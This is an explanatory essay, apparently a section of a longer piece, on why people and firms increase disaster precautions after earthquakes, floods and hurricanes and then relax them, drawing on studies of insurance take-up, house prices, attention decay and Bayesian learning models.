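Later price cuts also don't show whether higher prices caused the fall. The California Earthquake Authority cut its rates by about 45% over the 15 years to 2014, and take-up did not recover. But the average premium across all insurers kept rising until 2011, even after adjusting for inflation, perhaps because homes became more expensive to rebuild, so many households may never have seen a smaller bill.

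*Essays on the Demand for Catastrophe Insurance* (Lin, 2014) examines how insurance take-up changed where people reported feeling an earthquake between 2004 and 2011. Take-up rose slightly in the following year, and the effect was gone after that. The effect faded faster than in any of the flood studies, but hardly anyone in California experienced destructive shaking in those years, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to an earthquake like Northridge.

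Lin also found that the CEA charged a single rate within each of its 19 territories, even where the risk varied a lot. Researchers could use these territories to separate the causes of the fall in insurance. Neighbours on either side of a boundary have similar memories of earthquakes but may pay different prices, so if more people dropped their insurance on the more expensive side, price would be the likely reason. Within a territory, where similar houses cost the same to insure, researchers could compare places that Northridge shook hard with places it barely touched. If forgetting mattered, insurance should have fallen further where the earthquake had first increased it. Records of individual policies would be more direct evidence, since they could show how many owners left at the renewal that replaced their old policy with a mini-policy.

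### Phone calls are not policies

Later earthquakes have had little visible effect on sales. In 2014, the year of a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa, the number of CEA policies grew by 2.8%, from about 842,000 to 865,000. Growth had been almost zero the year before, but it had also reached 2.8% in 2009 and 2.5% in 2012. It slowed to 1.7% in 2015. Any increase from the Napa earthquake was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

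A much larger rise came in 2016, when the CEA lowered its rates and let customers choose deductibles from 5% to 25%. Insurance Journal's *The California Earthquake Authority 20 Years Later* (2016) reports that the CEA added more than 43,000 policies in ten months, compared with an average of about 12,000 a year over the previous decade. Pomeroy said the new options and prices were part of the reason, along with publicity about earthquakes abroad.

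After the deadly earthquakes in Mexico in September 2017, the CEA reported a "dramatic increase" in calls and website visits, which it attributed both to the earthquakes and to hurricanes in the southern United States. These reports suggest that attention rose, but they do not show whether more people bought insurance, because the CEA did not yet have sales figures for that month.

Some homeowners who call to buy insurance after an earthquake can't get it. The Los Angeles Times' *Twin Temblors Jolt Homeowner Interest in Insurance* (1992) describes homeowners phoning their agents after two earthquakes that June, when most insurers had temporarily stopped issuing policies. The California Earthquake Authority (CEA) does sell policies in the days after an earthquake, but they don't cover damage from that earthquake's aftershocks during the first 15 days after the main shock.

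The magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest in July 2019 was California's strongest in 20 years, but it struck a sparsely populated area. A month later, in *The Ridgecrest Earthquake*, Evans, Xu and Webb (2019) estimated that about 10% of housing units had earthquake insurance. They hoped the earthquake would persuade more people to protect themselves, but gave no figures for insurance sales after it.

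### Bolting the house down

Many older houses in California aren't bolted to their foundations, and strong shaking can slide them off. A basic retrofit adds the bolts. The California Residential Mitigation Program, which gives grants for this work, cites the finding that simple retrofits done before the Loma Prieta earthquake greatly reduced losses.

Few owners had done this work voluntarily. In Palm's 1989 survey, only 5% to 9% of respondents in each county reported taking any measure to reduce earthquake damage. By 1993, 20% to 25% of homes in the two Bay Area counties had bolts, but less than 10% did in the two southern counties. The 1989 question covered more kinds of work, and the north may have more old houses that need bolting, so Loma Prieta may not explain the whole difference. Still, more than three years after Loma Prieta, the Bay Area was well ahead on retrofits, even though Santa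 Clara's extra rise in insurance had disappeared.

Retrofits also make insurance cheaper. Since 2016 the CEA has taken up to 20% off the premium for retrofitted houses built before 1940, with smaller discounts for newer ones. Houses built since 1979 don't need the discount, because their normal rate already reflects the stronger building code. At the CEA's average premium of $719 in 2015, a 20% discount would save $144 a year and take about 21 years to cover a $3,000 retrofit, so a grant towards the initial cost is probably a stronger incentive.

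Unlike an insurance policy, the bolts don't need to be renewed, so they keep protecting the house after its owner stops worrying or sells it, even if the next owner doesn't know the bolts are there. But a policy can pay for damage that the bolts don't prevent.

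## How fast do news coverage, worry and house prices return to normal?

Online attention to a disaster usually halves within a day or two of its peak. Worry declines over a year or two, and the discount on houses in flood zones takes roughly four to nine years to disappear. The rise in flood insurance coverage lasts about as long. These figures come from different disasters, so the order is more certain than the durations.

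### News and searches

Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *Hurricanes and hashtags*, counted how often English-language tweets mentioned Atlantic hurricanes by name from 2009 to 2019. Use of most hurricane hashtags fell by half in one or two days. Seven of the eight most damaging storms took 8 to 15 days to get 90% of the mentions they would get in a year.

The exception was Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017 and killed more than 3,000 people. At its peak, Maria's hashtag was only about a tenth as common as Hurricane Irma's had been earlier that month, but it took more than five months to reach the 90% mark. People probably kept talking about Maria because the crisis in Puerto Rico continued.

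*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) tracked daily views of 206 English and 80 Spanish Wikipedia articles about aircraft accidents for 50 days after views peaked. Wikipedia views are a reasonable stand-in for web searches because they rise and fall together with Google searches. The first, steepest part of the decline in views usually ended after 3 to 10 days.

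Above about 40 deaths, deadlier crashes drew more English-language readers, but the death toll didn't affect how fast interest fell during the steep phase or how long that phase lasted. The airline's home region also affected the size of the peak. For the same number of deaths, a crash by a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many English-language views as one by an African airline.

News coverage can fade almost as quickly. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averages the mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths and describes the average as a short burst on top of a constant level. In the news, the burst shrinks in proportion to t^(−1.34), where t is the number of days since the death. On day 2 it is about 40% of its day 1 size, and on day 7 about 7%. After two weeks it is smaller than the constant level. Disasters may stay in the news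 longer, since reporters can also cover rebuilding and inquiries.

### An equation for fading attention

If attention kept halving every 1.3 days, almost none would be left after a month. In practice the decline slows down. In 2019 Cristian Candia and colleagues published an equation for this pattern, which Arnold and colleagues later fitted to hurricanes. It divides attention into two parts:

du/dt = −(p + r)u

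dv/dt = ru − qv

Candia and colleagues interpret u as attention that people sustain by talking to each other and v as attention that records sustain, such as books and articles. Conversation dies out at rate p and passes into records at rate r, and attention to the records fades at rate q. At the start u equals N and v is zero. Solving the two equations and adding u and v gives total attention:

S(t) = [N / (p + r − q)] × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

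The curve has two half-lives, ln 2/(p + r) for the fast part and ln 2/q for the slow part. For hurricane hashtags, the fast half-life averaged 1.3 days and the median slow half-life was 23 days. The table uses these half-lives and an invented figure of 5% for the share of attention leaving the fast part that passes to the slow part.

| Days after the peak | Fast decline only | Two-part equation |
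|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 59% | 61% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 2.1% |
| 90 | almost 0% | 0.4% |

Candia and colleagues fitted the equation to citations of physics papers and American patents, and to online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies, rather than to data on disasters. The time scales were also far longer, with conversation dominating for about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. The researchers had no record of attention over time for songs, films and biographies, so they compared how much present-day attention older and newer items received.

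*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that such a yearly model would not apply to day-to-day changes. However, the model fit most of the larger hurricanes reasonably well. It fit badly for some storms that came back into the news months later. Those storms raise the average slow half-life for hashtags to 156 days, so the median of 23 days is a better guide.

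Almost any mixture of people who lose interest quickly and people who lose it slowly would produce a similar curve, so even a good fit would not show that the two parts are conversation and records. Arnold and colleagues suggest instead that the fast part comes mostly from people affected by the storm, and the slow part mostly from reporters, charity workers and others who write about it or share information on the response.

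### Worry

Trumbo, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 201 Gulf Coast residents just after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 and again two years later (*An Assessment of Change in Risk Perception and Optimistic Bias for Hurricanes*, 2014). Over those two quiet years, the residents came to see hurricanes as less of a risk, and their optimistic bias, the tendency to think oneself safer than other people, grew.

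Worry also fell among people who had lost a great deal. CARISMAND, a European research project on culture and disasters, describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2009) of people who had evacuated from New Orleans because of Hurricane Katrina. All of them had suffered serious material losses, but they rated the risk lower after one year than shortly after the hurricane.

Two interviews can show that worry fell, but not when. It could have dropped in the first month and then stayed level, or declined steadily until the second interview. Estimating its half-life would require several surveys in the first year, so worry's place between news coverage and house prices is approximate.

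People may also worry less because they have prepared. Stanford University's *Hurricane risk perception drops after storms hit* (2024) describes research on residents of Texas and Florida over five years that included Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Michael. As time passed after a hurricane, people thought it less likely that one would injure them or damage their home. Those who had taken first steps, such as putting up shutters or storing food, often later misjudged their vulnerability to future storms. Shutters make a house safer, so some of the decline in worry could be justified, but stored food doesn't protect a house from damage.

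### House prices

Researchers can use house prices, rather than surveys, to measure beliefs about flood risk. Suppose a buyer expects a flood to cost $60,000 more than insurance would pay and puts the chance at 1% a year. The expected loss is $600 a year. At 5% interest, avoiding that loss forever is worth $12,000 today, so the buyer should offer $12,000 less than for an identical house on higher ground. If a flood elsewhere in the county convinces the buyer that the chance is 2%, the discount should double to $24,000, which on a $200,000 house is a rise from 6% to 12%.

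The main problem with using insurance purchases to measure belief is that a law or a three-year aid condition may require them. House prices avoid this problem because no such rule makes buyers offer less after a flood. Prices also reflect the views of buyers who never take out a policy.

Bin and Landry (2013), in *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums*, studied house sales in Pitt County, North Carolina, which flooded after Hurricane Fran in 1996 and again after Hurricane Floyd in 1999. They compared price changes inside and outside flood zones, allowing for other differences between the houses. They detected no flood-zone discount before Fran. After Fran, prices in flood zones fell by 5.7% relative to prices outside them, and after Floyd they fell by 8.8%. In a separate analysis of later sales, from a period with no major flood, the discount shrank over time and had essentially disappeared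 five or six years after Floyd.

Ajita Atreya, Susana Ferreira and Warren Kriesel found a similar pattern in sales of single-family houses in Dougherty County, Georgia, from 1985 to 2004. Prices in the 100-year floodplain fell significantly after the 1994 "flood of the century," but the discount was gone four to nine years later, depending on how they assumed it shrank over time. With that much uncertainty in one county, the data can't show whether house prices recover faster or slower than people let their insurance lapse.

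Part of the discount on houses after a flood may reflect damage rather than the risk of another flood. The 1994 flood displaced almost 22,000 people, according to *Property Prices in Inundated Areas* (2015), and a house with a ruined ground floor is worth less whatever the buyer believes about the next flood. The discount could then shrink because owners finish their repairs. Daniel Hallstrom and Kerry Smith studied a Florida county that Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed in 1992, where damage could explain hardly any of the change in prices. They found that prices in the county's flood zones fell by 19% relative to the rest of the county.

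Insurance still affects house prices. If a policy covered every loss and its premium never changed, a buyer could become much more worried about floods without offering less for a house. Where many owners have insurance, the discount on flood-prone houses therefore understates the change in belief. Rising premiums increase the discount even if nobody's beliefs have changed, because they make a house more expensive to own.

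In New York, premium increases, Hurricane Sandy and new flood maps all arrived within about a year. Gibson, Mullins and Hill (2018) estimated the effect of each from the city's property sales between 2003 and 2017. Properties that Sandy spared but the new maps placed in the floodplain lost 18% of their value. The maps changed both what buyers knew about the risk and which properties fell under the insurance rules, so Gibson and colleagues needed a theoretical model to divide the fall between premiums and beliefs. The two are easier to separate in Pitt and Dougherty counties, because a flood there did not change a property's premium at the time.

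As with insurance, house prices can recover without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers who worry less about floods outbid the people who remember one.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs proposed a general explanation of why the public loses interest in problems that remain unsolved. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

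1. Before the public notices the problem, it is already serious, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that solving it would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from people who benefit from the current arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and by then another problem is usually attracting attention.
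5. The problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that directly hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Floods fit the first condition well, since most people in a country are unaffected by any given flood. They also fit the third once the water has gone down and news outlets stop showing pictures of it.

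Downs's explanation for the decline in interest fits disasters less well. Twitter users lost interest in most hurricanes within days, before anyone could have worked out the cost of preventing damage from the next one. Competition from other news more likely explains such a fast decline. Discouragement about costs might explain a slower loss of interest over months or years, but Downs didn't say how long his stages last, so his theory is hard to test against measurements of interest over time.

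Downs expected some effects to last. Governments may create new agencies and programmes when public interest peaks, and these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981, though other departments kept some of the office's programmes, including Head Start.

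*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory by counting each time the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Peters and Hogwood grouped these 2,071 changes by policy area and decade, and almost every area had a clear peak. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was 66% higher afterwards on average, as the theory would predict.

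That average provides weaker support than it seems to. Transportation had about 20 changes per decade before its peak in the 1960s and 22 in the decade after. Housing, which is not among the five areas, peaked in the 1940s and had about the same activity before and after. Education is among the five, but by Peters and Hogwood's own count it peaked in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so there is no later period to compare.

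The measure also doesn't show whether agencies survive, because it counts abolishing one as activity. Peters and Hogwood do show that governments often replace organisations they had created in a rush. In commerce, which includes labour, replacements made up 38% of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. So an agency can disappear while another carries on much of its work.

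Peters and Hogwood compared these changes with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Government seems to respond while people are worried or soon after, though data grouped by decade are too coarse to show whether the delay is one year or ten.

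Peters and Hogwood doubted that problems caused by wars or energy crises would go through the cycle in the same way, because the event itself keeps drawing attention, as the Second World War did until it ended. Most floods and earthquakes are over in days, so interest has far more time to fade before the next one.

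## Is the cause learning, ease of recall or forgetting?

A homeowner who buys flood insurance after a flood and drops it a few years later may be reasoning well from the evidence, giving old floods too little weight, or no longer thinking about floods. The policy may also have ended because the risk changed, or because the owner sold the house to someone who never saw the flood. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better records of past floods would help a newcomer who doesn't know the history, but not an owner who knows it and no longer thinks about it.

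### How much should one flood change an estimate?

For Bayesian learning, Gallagher uses a standard formula. It assumes that each year either has a flood or doesn't, and that the chance is the same every year but unknown. The homeowner's estimate is

expected yearly flood probability = (S + a) / (t + a + b)

Here S is the number of floods seen, t is the number of years observed, and a and b set the prior, the belief held before seeing any records. The prior works like extra years of imaginary records, a of them with a flood and b without. If a = 1 and b = 9, a homeowner with no records would put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 10 and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from ten years of data.

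Suppose t = 50 and a + b = 10. A flood in the latest year adds 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points, to the estimate. After nine more dry years, the same flood adds 1/69, which is 87% of the original addition. The addition would take 60 years to halve. Someone who learns this way should barely react to one more flood and then stay at the new estimate for a long time.

A homeowner might instead give older years less weight. If an event k years old has weight d^k, with d between 0 and 1, the estimate becomes

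expected yearly flood probability = (S′ + a) / (t′ + a + b)

where S′ adds up the weights of the flood years and t′ adds up the weights of all the years. With d = 0.8, the latest year counts fully, the one before it counts 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. Fifty years of records are then worth only about five. One flood adds 1/15, four times as much as before, and after nine years 0.8^9, or 13%, of that addition remains. Its half-life is just over three years.

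| Years since the flood | Addition with full memory | Share remaining | Addition with d = 0.8 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 points | 100% | 6.7 points | 100% |
| 3 | 1.6 points | 95% | 3.4 points | 51% |
| 9 | 1.4 points | 87% | 0.9 points | 13% |
| 15 | 1.3 points | 80% | 0.2 points | 4% |

Only the version with discounting resembles the insurance data, in which the effect of a flood becomes undetectable within a decade. Discounting explains both the fall and the size of the initial rise. When people give old evidence little weight, a new flood makes up a large share of the evidence they still count, and its weight then shrinks as it ages.

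### Testing the formulas on insurance data

Gallagher used the record of declared floods since 1958 to calculate how likely a homeowner in each place would have considered a flood each year, for values of d from 0 to 1.05. (Above 1, older floods would count for more than recent ones.) The homeowners' priors were based on the average flood rate in the country, the state or the county, and the county version also varied how firmly they held that initial belief. For each prior, Gallagher chose the d whose probabilities best tracked insurance purchases, then checked whether the simulated beliefs and the number of policies changed in the same way in the years around a flood.

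The full-memory model fitted poorly. It generally predicted too small a jump in insurance and too slow a decline. According to the American Economic Association's summary, insurance in that model takes about 15 years longer to return to its old level than it did in reality. The effect lasts even longer in the worked example, partly because that homeowner has 50 years of records, while the simulated homeowners start counting in 1958 and have only 22 years when the insurance data begin in 1980. Whenever a prior gave an acceptable fit, the best value of d was below 1. In the county version, very firm priors never fitted, because a firm prior makes people slow to change their minds, just as a long record does.

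A model can fit homeowners' behavior well even if they don't calculate probabilities. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues describe an experiment on risky decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. In another experiment, on buying insurance, many participants would pay nothing for cover, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to worry about. People who think this way might ignore the risk of floods until one happens, then ignore the risk again once that flood seems remote.

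"Discounting" describes only how much weight people give to past floods, and they could give older floods less weight for different reasons. They might forget them, or they might remember a flood from 20 years ago well but wrongly believe that it tells them little about the risk today.

### People who never saw the flood

A flood's average effect on residents' estimates can shrink even if nobody forgets the flood, partly because people move away. Suppose residents learn perfectly from the years they have lived in a town but know nothing about earlier floods. Again let a + b = 10, and consider a group with five years' experience, including the flood year. The flood adds 1/15 to their estimate, as much as it does for the homeowner with d = 0.8. Nine years later, those who stayed have 14 years' experience, and the flood adds 1/24, or 63% of the original amount. If 5.5% of residents move away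 each year, about 60% of the group is still there by then. Their replacements know nothing about the flood, so the average effect across these homes is about 38% of what it was at first. With a weaker prior, a + b = 2, it would be about 26%.

Gallagher ran a full simulation along these lines with a yearly migration rate of 5.5%, the average that tax records show for American counties from 1980 to 2007. The best fit still had d below 1, but for many of the priors the data could no longer rule out d = 1, which means no discounting. For this to work, newcomers only need to judge the risk from a short history, and they don't have to be unusually optimistic.

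The county rate leaves out people who move within a county. A family that moves across town gives up its policy but still remembers the flood, so houses change hands faster than people who remember the flood leave the county.

Town totals can't separate forgetting from turnover, because they don't show whose policies ended. The indirect evidence is mixed. The faster decline in growing communities fits the turnover explanation. But that explanation also predicts a bigger jump after a flood in places with many new residents, and Gallagher found none in counties with high migration. Floods also didn't lead to more migration.

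Turnover is unlikely to be the whole explanation. New insurance policies typically lapse sooner than people move house, so many owners must drop their insurance without moving. But that comparison includes people who bought policies in years without a flood. The survey of Gulf Coast residents after Hurricane Katrina is more direct evidence, because researchers interviewed the same people twice and their sense of risk still fell.

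Records of individual households could show how much each explanation contributes. If forgetting is the main cause, owners who lived through a flood and stayed should drop their policies over the years. If the main cause is turnover, those owners should mostly keep their policies, and most lapses should happen when houses are sold. A cluster of lapses exactly three years after a disaster would instead suggest that the rules on federal aid are the cause.

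Some of the necessary data exists. *To Improve Is to Change?* (Ortega and Petkov, 2024) used the insurance history of every federal flood policy to study the effects of the 2021 pricing reform. A researcher would still have to link such histories to house sales and to maps of which buildings flooded. That is hard with the records Petkov and Ortega used for New York, which give a policy's census tract but not its address.

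### Ease of recall

Another possible explanation is the availability heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Just after a flood, people recall it easily, so another seems likely. Five years later, a homeowner may remember the flood well if asked about it, but not think of it when the insurance renewal notice arrives. If this explanation is right, the homeowner still has the information, so a reminder could restore the concern without adding any new evidence.

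The strongest support comes from the rise in insurance in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one. Gallagher found that local stations in these markets carried more stories about large floods than stations in markets without a flood. They carried 4.3 times as many when an above-median share of the market's population lived in the flooded area, and 2.3 times as many when the share was smaller. That may be why insurance rose more when more of the market flooded. Someone learning about risk could also reasonably take a widespread flood more seriously, but they would consider whether the flooded places resembled their own, which viewers seem not to have done.

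Ease of recall explains other findings less well. In a crude comparison, Gallagher found that the rise in insurance take-up did not differ detectably with the cost of the flood, although a devastating flood should be easier to recall than a minor one.

Ease of recall and learning with discounting both predict a quick rise followed by a fall, so the simulations can't distinguish them, but an experiment could. Researchers might send some owners a photograph of the last flood in their town shortly before their insurance renewal date, and send others nothing. If the photograph led more owners to renew, even though they already knew everything it showed, recall would be the more likely explanation.

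Relying on memorable examples may be reasonable. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that people with little time can consider only a few possible outcomes, so it helps if the most extreme ones come to mind first. It shows that the resulting estimate leans towards extreme outcomes but varies less, which can make it more accurate overall. In its model, the strength of a memory is proportional to how far the outcome was from what the person was used to. That could explain a strong reaction to a flood, but not why the reaction fades, unless memories also weaken over time.

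### Cases where the lesson lasts

The decline isn't universal. Just outside New York's floodplain, the rise in insurance after Hurricane Sandy lasted, which Petkov and Ortega attribute to learning.

Bayesian learning can produce such a lasting change if a flood overturns a belief instead of adding one more event to a long record. Suppose a household thinks there is a 95% chance that its house is safe, with a flood risk of 0.1% a year, and a 5% chance that the house is exposed, with a risk of 2% a year. Its overall estimate of the risk is about 0.2% a year. A flood is 20 times as likely if the house is exposed, so after one the household should raise the probability that the house is exposed to 51%, and its estimate of the yearly risk to 1.1%. Nine years without another flood lower these figures only to 47% and 1.0%, because even an exposed house has an 83% chance of staying dry that long.

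So one flood can justify a large, lasting increase in insurance among people who had thought they were safe. The same increase is harder to justify in a town with decades of flood records, and dropping the insurance a few years later is even harder to justify.

Learning without discounting also fits how people responded to a group of childhood leukaemia cases in Churchill County, Nevada. Luber, Blount and colleagues count 16 children diagnosed there between 1997 and 2002, when fewer than two cases would be normal. In a 2004 study, the economist Lucas Davis found that house prices in the county fell as the news spread, by amounts that a standard learning model could explain.

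*Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (Gallagher, 2014) suggests that the difference arises because the cancer cases in Davis's study came within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades. The two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart over three years, because even with d = 0.8, a case from three years ago would keep about half its weight. Davis's result therefore shows that people can respond sensibly to a sudden run of evidence, but not that they would still remember it ten years later.

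### Stock market crashes and hurricane deductibles

Memories of bad years in the stock market fade too, but more slowly. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007. For each household, it averaged the yearly stock returns since the head of the household was born, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent and distant years. People who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them.

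Malmendier and Nagel illustrate this with 2008, when American shares lost about 36% after inflation, compared with an average yearly gain of 8.2% since 1871. For someone aged 30 in 2009, 2008 has a weight of 6.7% in the average. The weight falls to 3.8% at age 40 and 1.7% at age 60. If every year of life counted equally, the weights would be 3.3%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Some of the decline would therefore happen even with full memory, because each new year reduces the share of earlier ones. But after 30 years the estimated weight is a quarter of its original size, compared with half under equal weighting.

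After ten years, the crash retains 57% of its weight, compared with 11% for a flood when d = 0.8. The crash is estimated to have lowered the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about six percentage points, from around 20%, and to have had half that effect on 60-year-olds. The larger effect on younger people fits the turnover explanation for floods, in which people with a short history react most strongly to a new event.

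The surveys don't show whether people changed their beliefs, became less willing to take risks, or both. Changed beliefs seem to be at least part of the cause, because people who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about the future of shares. Bad years for bonds made people avoid bonds but not shares, and bad years for shares had no effect on their investment in bonds. A general fear of losing money would probably have affected both.

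In *The representative heuristic and catastrophe-related risk behaviors*, Volkman-Wise, Eckles and colleagues (2020) studied customers of Citizens, a publicly backed insurer of high-risk Florida homes, during the violent hurricane years of 2004 and 2005 and the calmer years around them. They tracked about a million policies, including renewals and claims, and measured demand for insurance by the deductible customers chose (Melancon, *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*). The larger the catastrophic loss, the lower the deductible at the next renewal.

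The effect shrank as time passed after the losses. Because the study follows individual policyholders, newcomers can't explain the decline, though they might explain the one in the flood data. Volkman-Wise and colleagues attribute it to the representativeness heuristic, which makes people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs and too much to recent events. In the learning formula, that is like having a weak prior and a short record. They calculate that after one catastrophe, policyholders overestimated the probability of another by nearly 50%. If the true chance was 20% a year, for example, policyholders acted as though it was almost 30%.

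That figure depends on the researchers' estimate of the true chance, which is hard to measure for rare events. Owners may also choose lower deductibles because they have just had to find several thousand dollars for repairs and know how painful that is, even if they don't think another hurricane is any more likely.

David Eckles, one of the researchers, told Melancon that one storm never affects the true probability. But nobody knows it exactly, so a storm can still be a good reason to revise an estimate. The mistake is to revise too much, or to treat a few calm years as strong evidence that the risk is low.

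### When old evidence should count for less

If the risk itself changes over time, recent years are a better guide to it than old ones, and it is correct to discount the old ones. Reacting more strongly to a recent flood would also make sense if one flood made another more likely the next year. Gallagher tested for this in counties with at least two floods and found no significant sign of it (p = 0.30), but with only 18 years of records and a median of three floods per county, the test could have missed a weak effect.

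The assumption that flood risk stayed constant from 1958 to 2007 is harder to check. Gallagher points out that the government revised very few flood maps after first drawing them in the 1970s and early 1980s, but this is weak evidence of constant risk because officials might have been slow to update the maps. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues count 282 presidential disaster declarations from 1966 to 1975 and 545 from 1996 to 2005, and floods account for nearly two-thirds of the declarations since 1958. More floods may have occurred, more people may have lived where they struck, or presidents may have become more willing to declare disasters. A homeowner who had noticed only the trend might reasonably have given recent decades more weight when judging flood risk.

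Even so, a slowly changing risk wouldn't justify forgetting a flood within nine years. With d = 0.95, 50 years of records count as only about 18 years, and roughly 62% of a flood's effect remains after nine years. A d of 0.8 would be justified only if the risk changed so quickly that records more than a few years old were nearly useless.

Some financial risks may change rapidly. Wachter and Zhu (2024), in *Learning with Rare Disasters*, model investors who can't observe the probability of an economic disaster but know that it varies. When a disaster occurs, they have good reason to think the probability has risen, so share prices fall further than the direct damage would explain. Even if they reason correctly, they can go on believing the risk is high for years after it has dropped. In this model, changing risk makes the first reaction stronger but doesn't make people relax quickly.

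Ignoring old floods could also be reasonable if learning about them took a lot of effort. American communities must display their flood maps, and people who buy homes in the floodplain receive flood-zone documents, so most of these buyers can easily learn their zone. But the zone summarizes the risk, and knowing it may not bring to mind a past flood in the home.

Households can have good reasons to drop insurance that are unrelated to their estimate of the risk. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that many people live from one pay cheque to the next, and may have to choose between flood insurance and replacing worn tyres. Such choices could explain many individual lapses. They are less likely to explain a town-wide drop in coverage a few years after every flood, because a whole town's income is unlikely to fall each time.

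### Too much insurance afterwards, or too little before?

Discounting can cause both errors. Suppose a homeowner has a = 1, b = 9 and d = 0.8, and the true chance of a flood is 10% a year. After a long period without floods, the homeowner's estimate is 6.7%. A flood doubles it to 13.3%. It then falls to about 10% after three years and 7.6% after nine. The homeowner overestimates the risk for about three years and then underestimates it until the next flood.

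*Representativeness and managing catastrophe risk* (Volkman-Wise, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. People who underweight their prior beliefs may buy no insurance before a disaster, even at a subsidised price, but afterwards may buy more than other people would, even at an unfairly high price.

There is some evidence that people overreact. Florida policyholders seem to have overestimated the chance of another catastrophe, and viewers bought flood insurance after floods that were little evidence of the risk to their own homes. But there is also survey evidence that experience changes people's estimates too little. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006), in *National survey evidence on disasters and relief*, asked a representative sample of Americans to estimate their risk of dying in four types of natural disaster. Most thought their own risk was below average. Those who had experienced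 a disaster gave higher estimates, but the increase was smaller than a reasonable calculation would require. People might overestimate the chance that a disaster will damage their houses while underestimating the chance that it will kill them.

Buying too little insurance probably costs households more than buying too much. A household that buys too much wastes some of its premium, while one with no insurance can lose most of what it owns. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues say that uninsured survivors of Hurricane Katrina, who had heard many warnings in the years before, often told people, "Had I known it would be this bad, I would have purchased it."

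Still, going without insurance isn't always a mistake. Gallagher notes that most homeowners in the federal programme paid 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, to cover its running costs, so someone with enough savings might sensibly have declined the insurance. Buying a policy the year after a flood and dropping it nine years later is harder to defend if the price, the risk and the household's finances haven't changed. Nine years without a flood is too little evidence to justify the change, so at least one of those decisions was probably wrong.

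## Do companies keep spending on security after a breach?

Like homeowners, managers whose firms narrowly escape a hurricane take extra precautions for about a year and then drop them. One might expect companies' precautions to last longer, because homeowners decide about insurance rarely and mostly alone, while companies have finance directors, committees and records, as well as shareholders who lose money when managers misjudge a risk.

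Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, measured how much cash firms held, since firms keep cash partly as a buffer against sudden losses. They took the 15 American hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that did more than $5 billion of damage, and sorted almost 12,000 firms by headquarters location. They then compared the near misses, which were firms in undamaged counties close to the disaster zone, with firms farther away.

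The near-miss firms' extra cash peaked at 1.16% of their total assets two quarters after the hurricane, or about $15 million for the average firm. It had fallen to 0.59% after a year, and after two years it was too small to distinguish from zero. These firms normally held about 18% of their assets in cash, so their cash holdings rose by roughly 6% at the peak. That is a little less than the rise in flood insurance after a flood, and it disappeared sooner than in any of the flood studies. The true peak may be lower, because the firms' cash was already 0.4 percentage points above its usual level in the quarter before the hurricane, though that difference was not statistically significant.

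### Was the extra cash a mistake?

Dessaint and Matray argue that the managers overreacted. A hurricane cost the firms it hit about $14 million each, and the near-miss firms had about a 6% chance of being hit. These firms put aside $15 million, although their expected loss was only about $0.8 million.

I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a firm keeps the cash it holds but doesn't get an insurance premium back. To cover a $14 million loss from its own cash, a firm needs about $14 million in hand, however unlikely the loss is. It gives up the return it could have earned on that money. The near-miss firms earned 0.4% on their cash when Treasury bills paid 4.1%, so holding $15 million for a year cost them around $0.55 million before tax.

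The timing is better evidence, because one hurricane did not make another more likely in the following years. A manager who had learned something true about the risk had no reason to forget it within two years. Firms also raised their cash holdings by about two percentage points the first and second times a hurricane narrowly missed them, but not at all from the third time on. If they had been responding to damage to the regional economy, they should have raised their holdings every time. American firms in earthquake zones even built up cash after violent earthquakes abroad.

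Shareholders seem to have thought the money was wasted. In the year after a hurricane, an extra dollar of cash added 29 cents less to the market value of a firm the storm had narrowly missed than to the value of a firm far away.

Communities that flood repeatedly buy extra insurance each time, whereas these managers got used to near misses. Experience may not have taught them the right amount of caution, since Dessaint and Matray point out that their results can't show whether the experienced firms were properly prepared in calm years.

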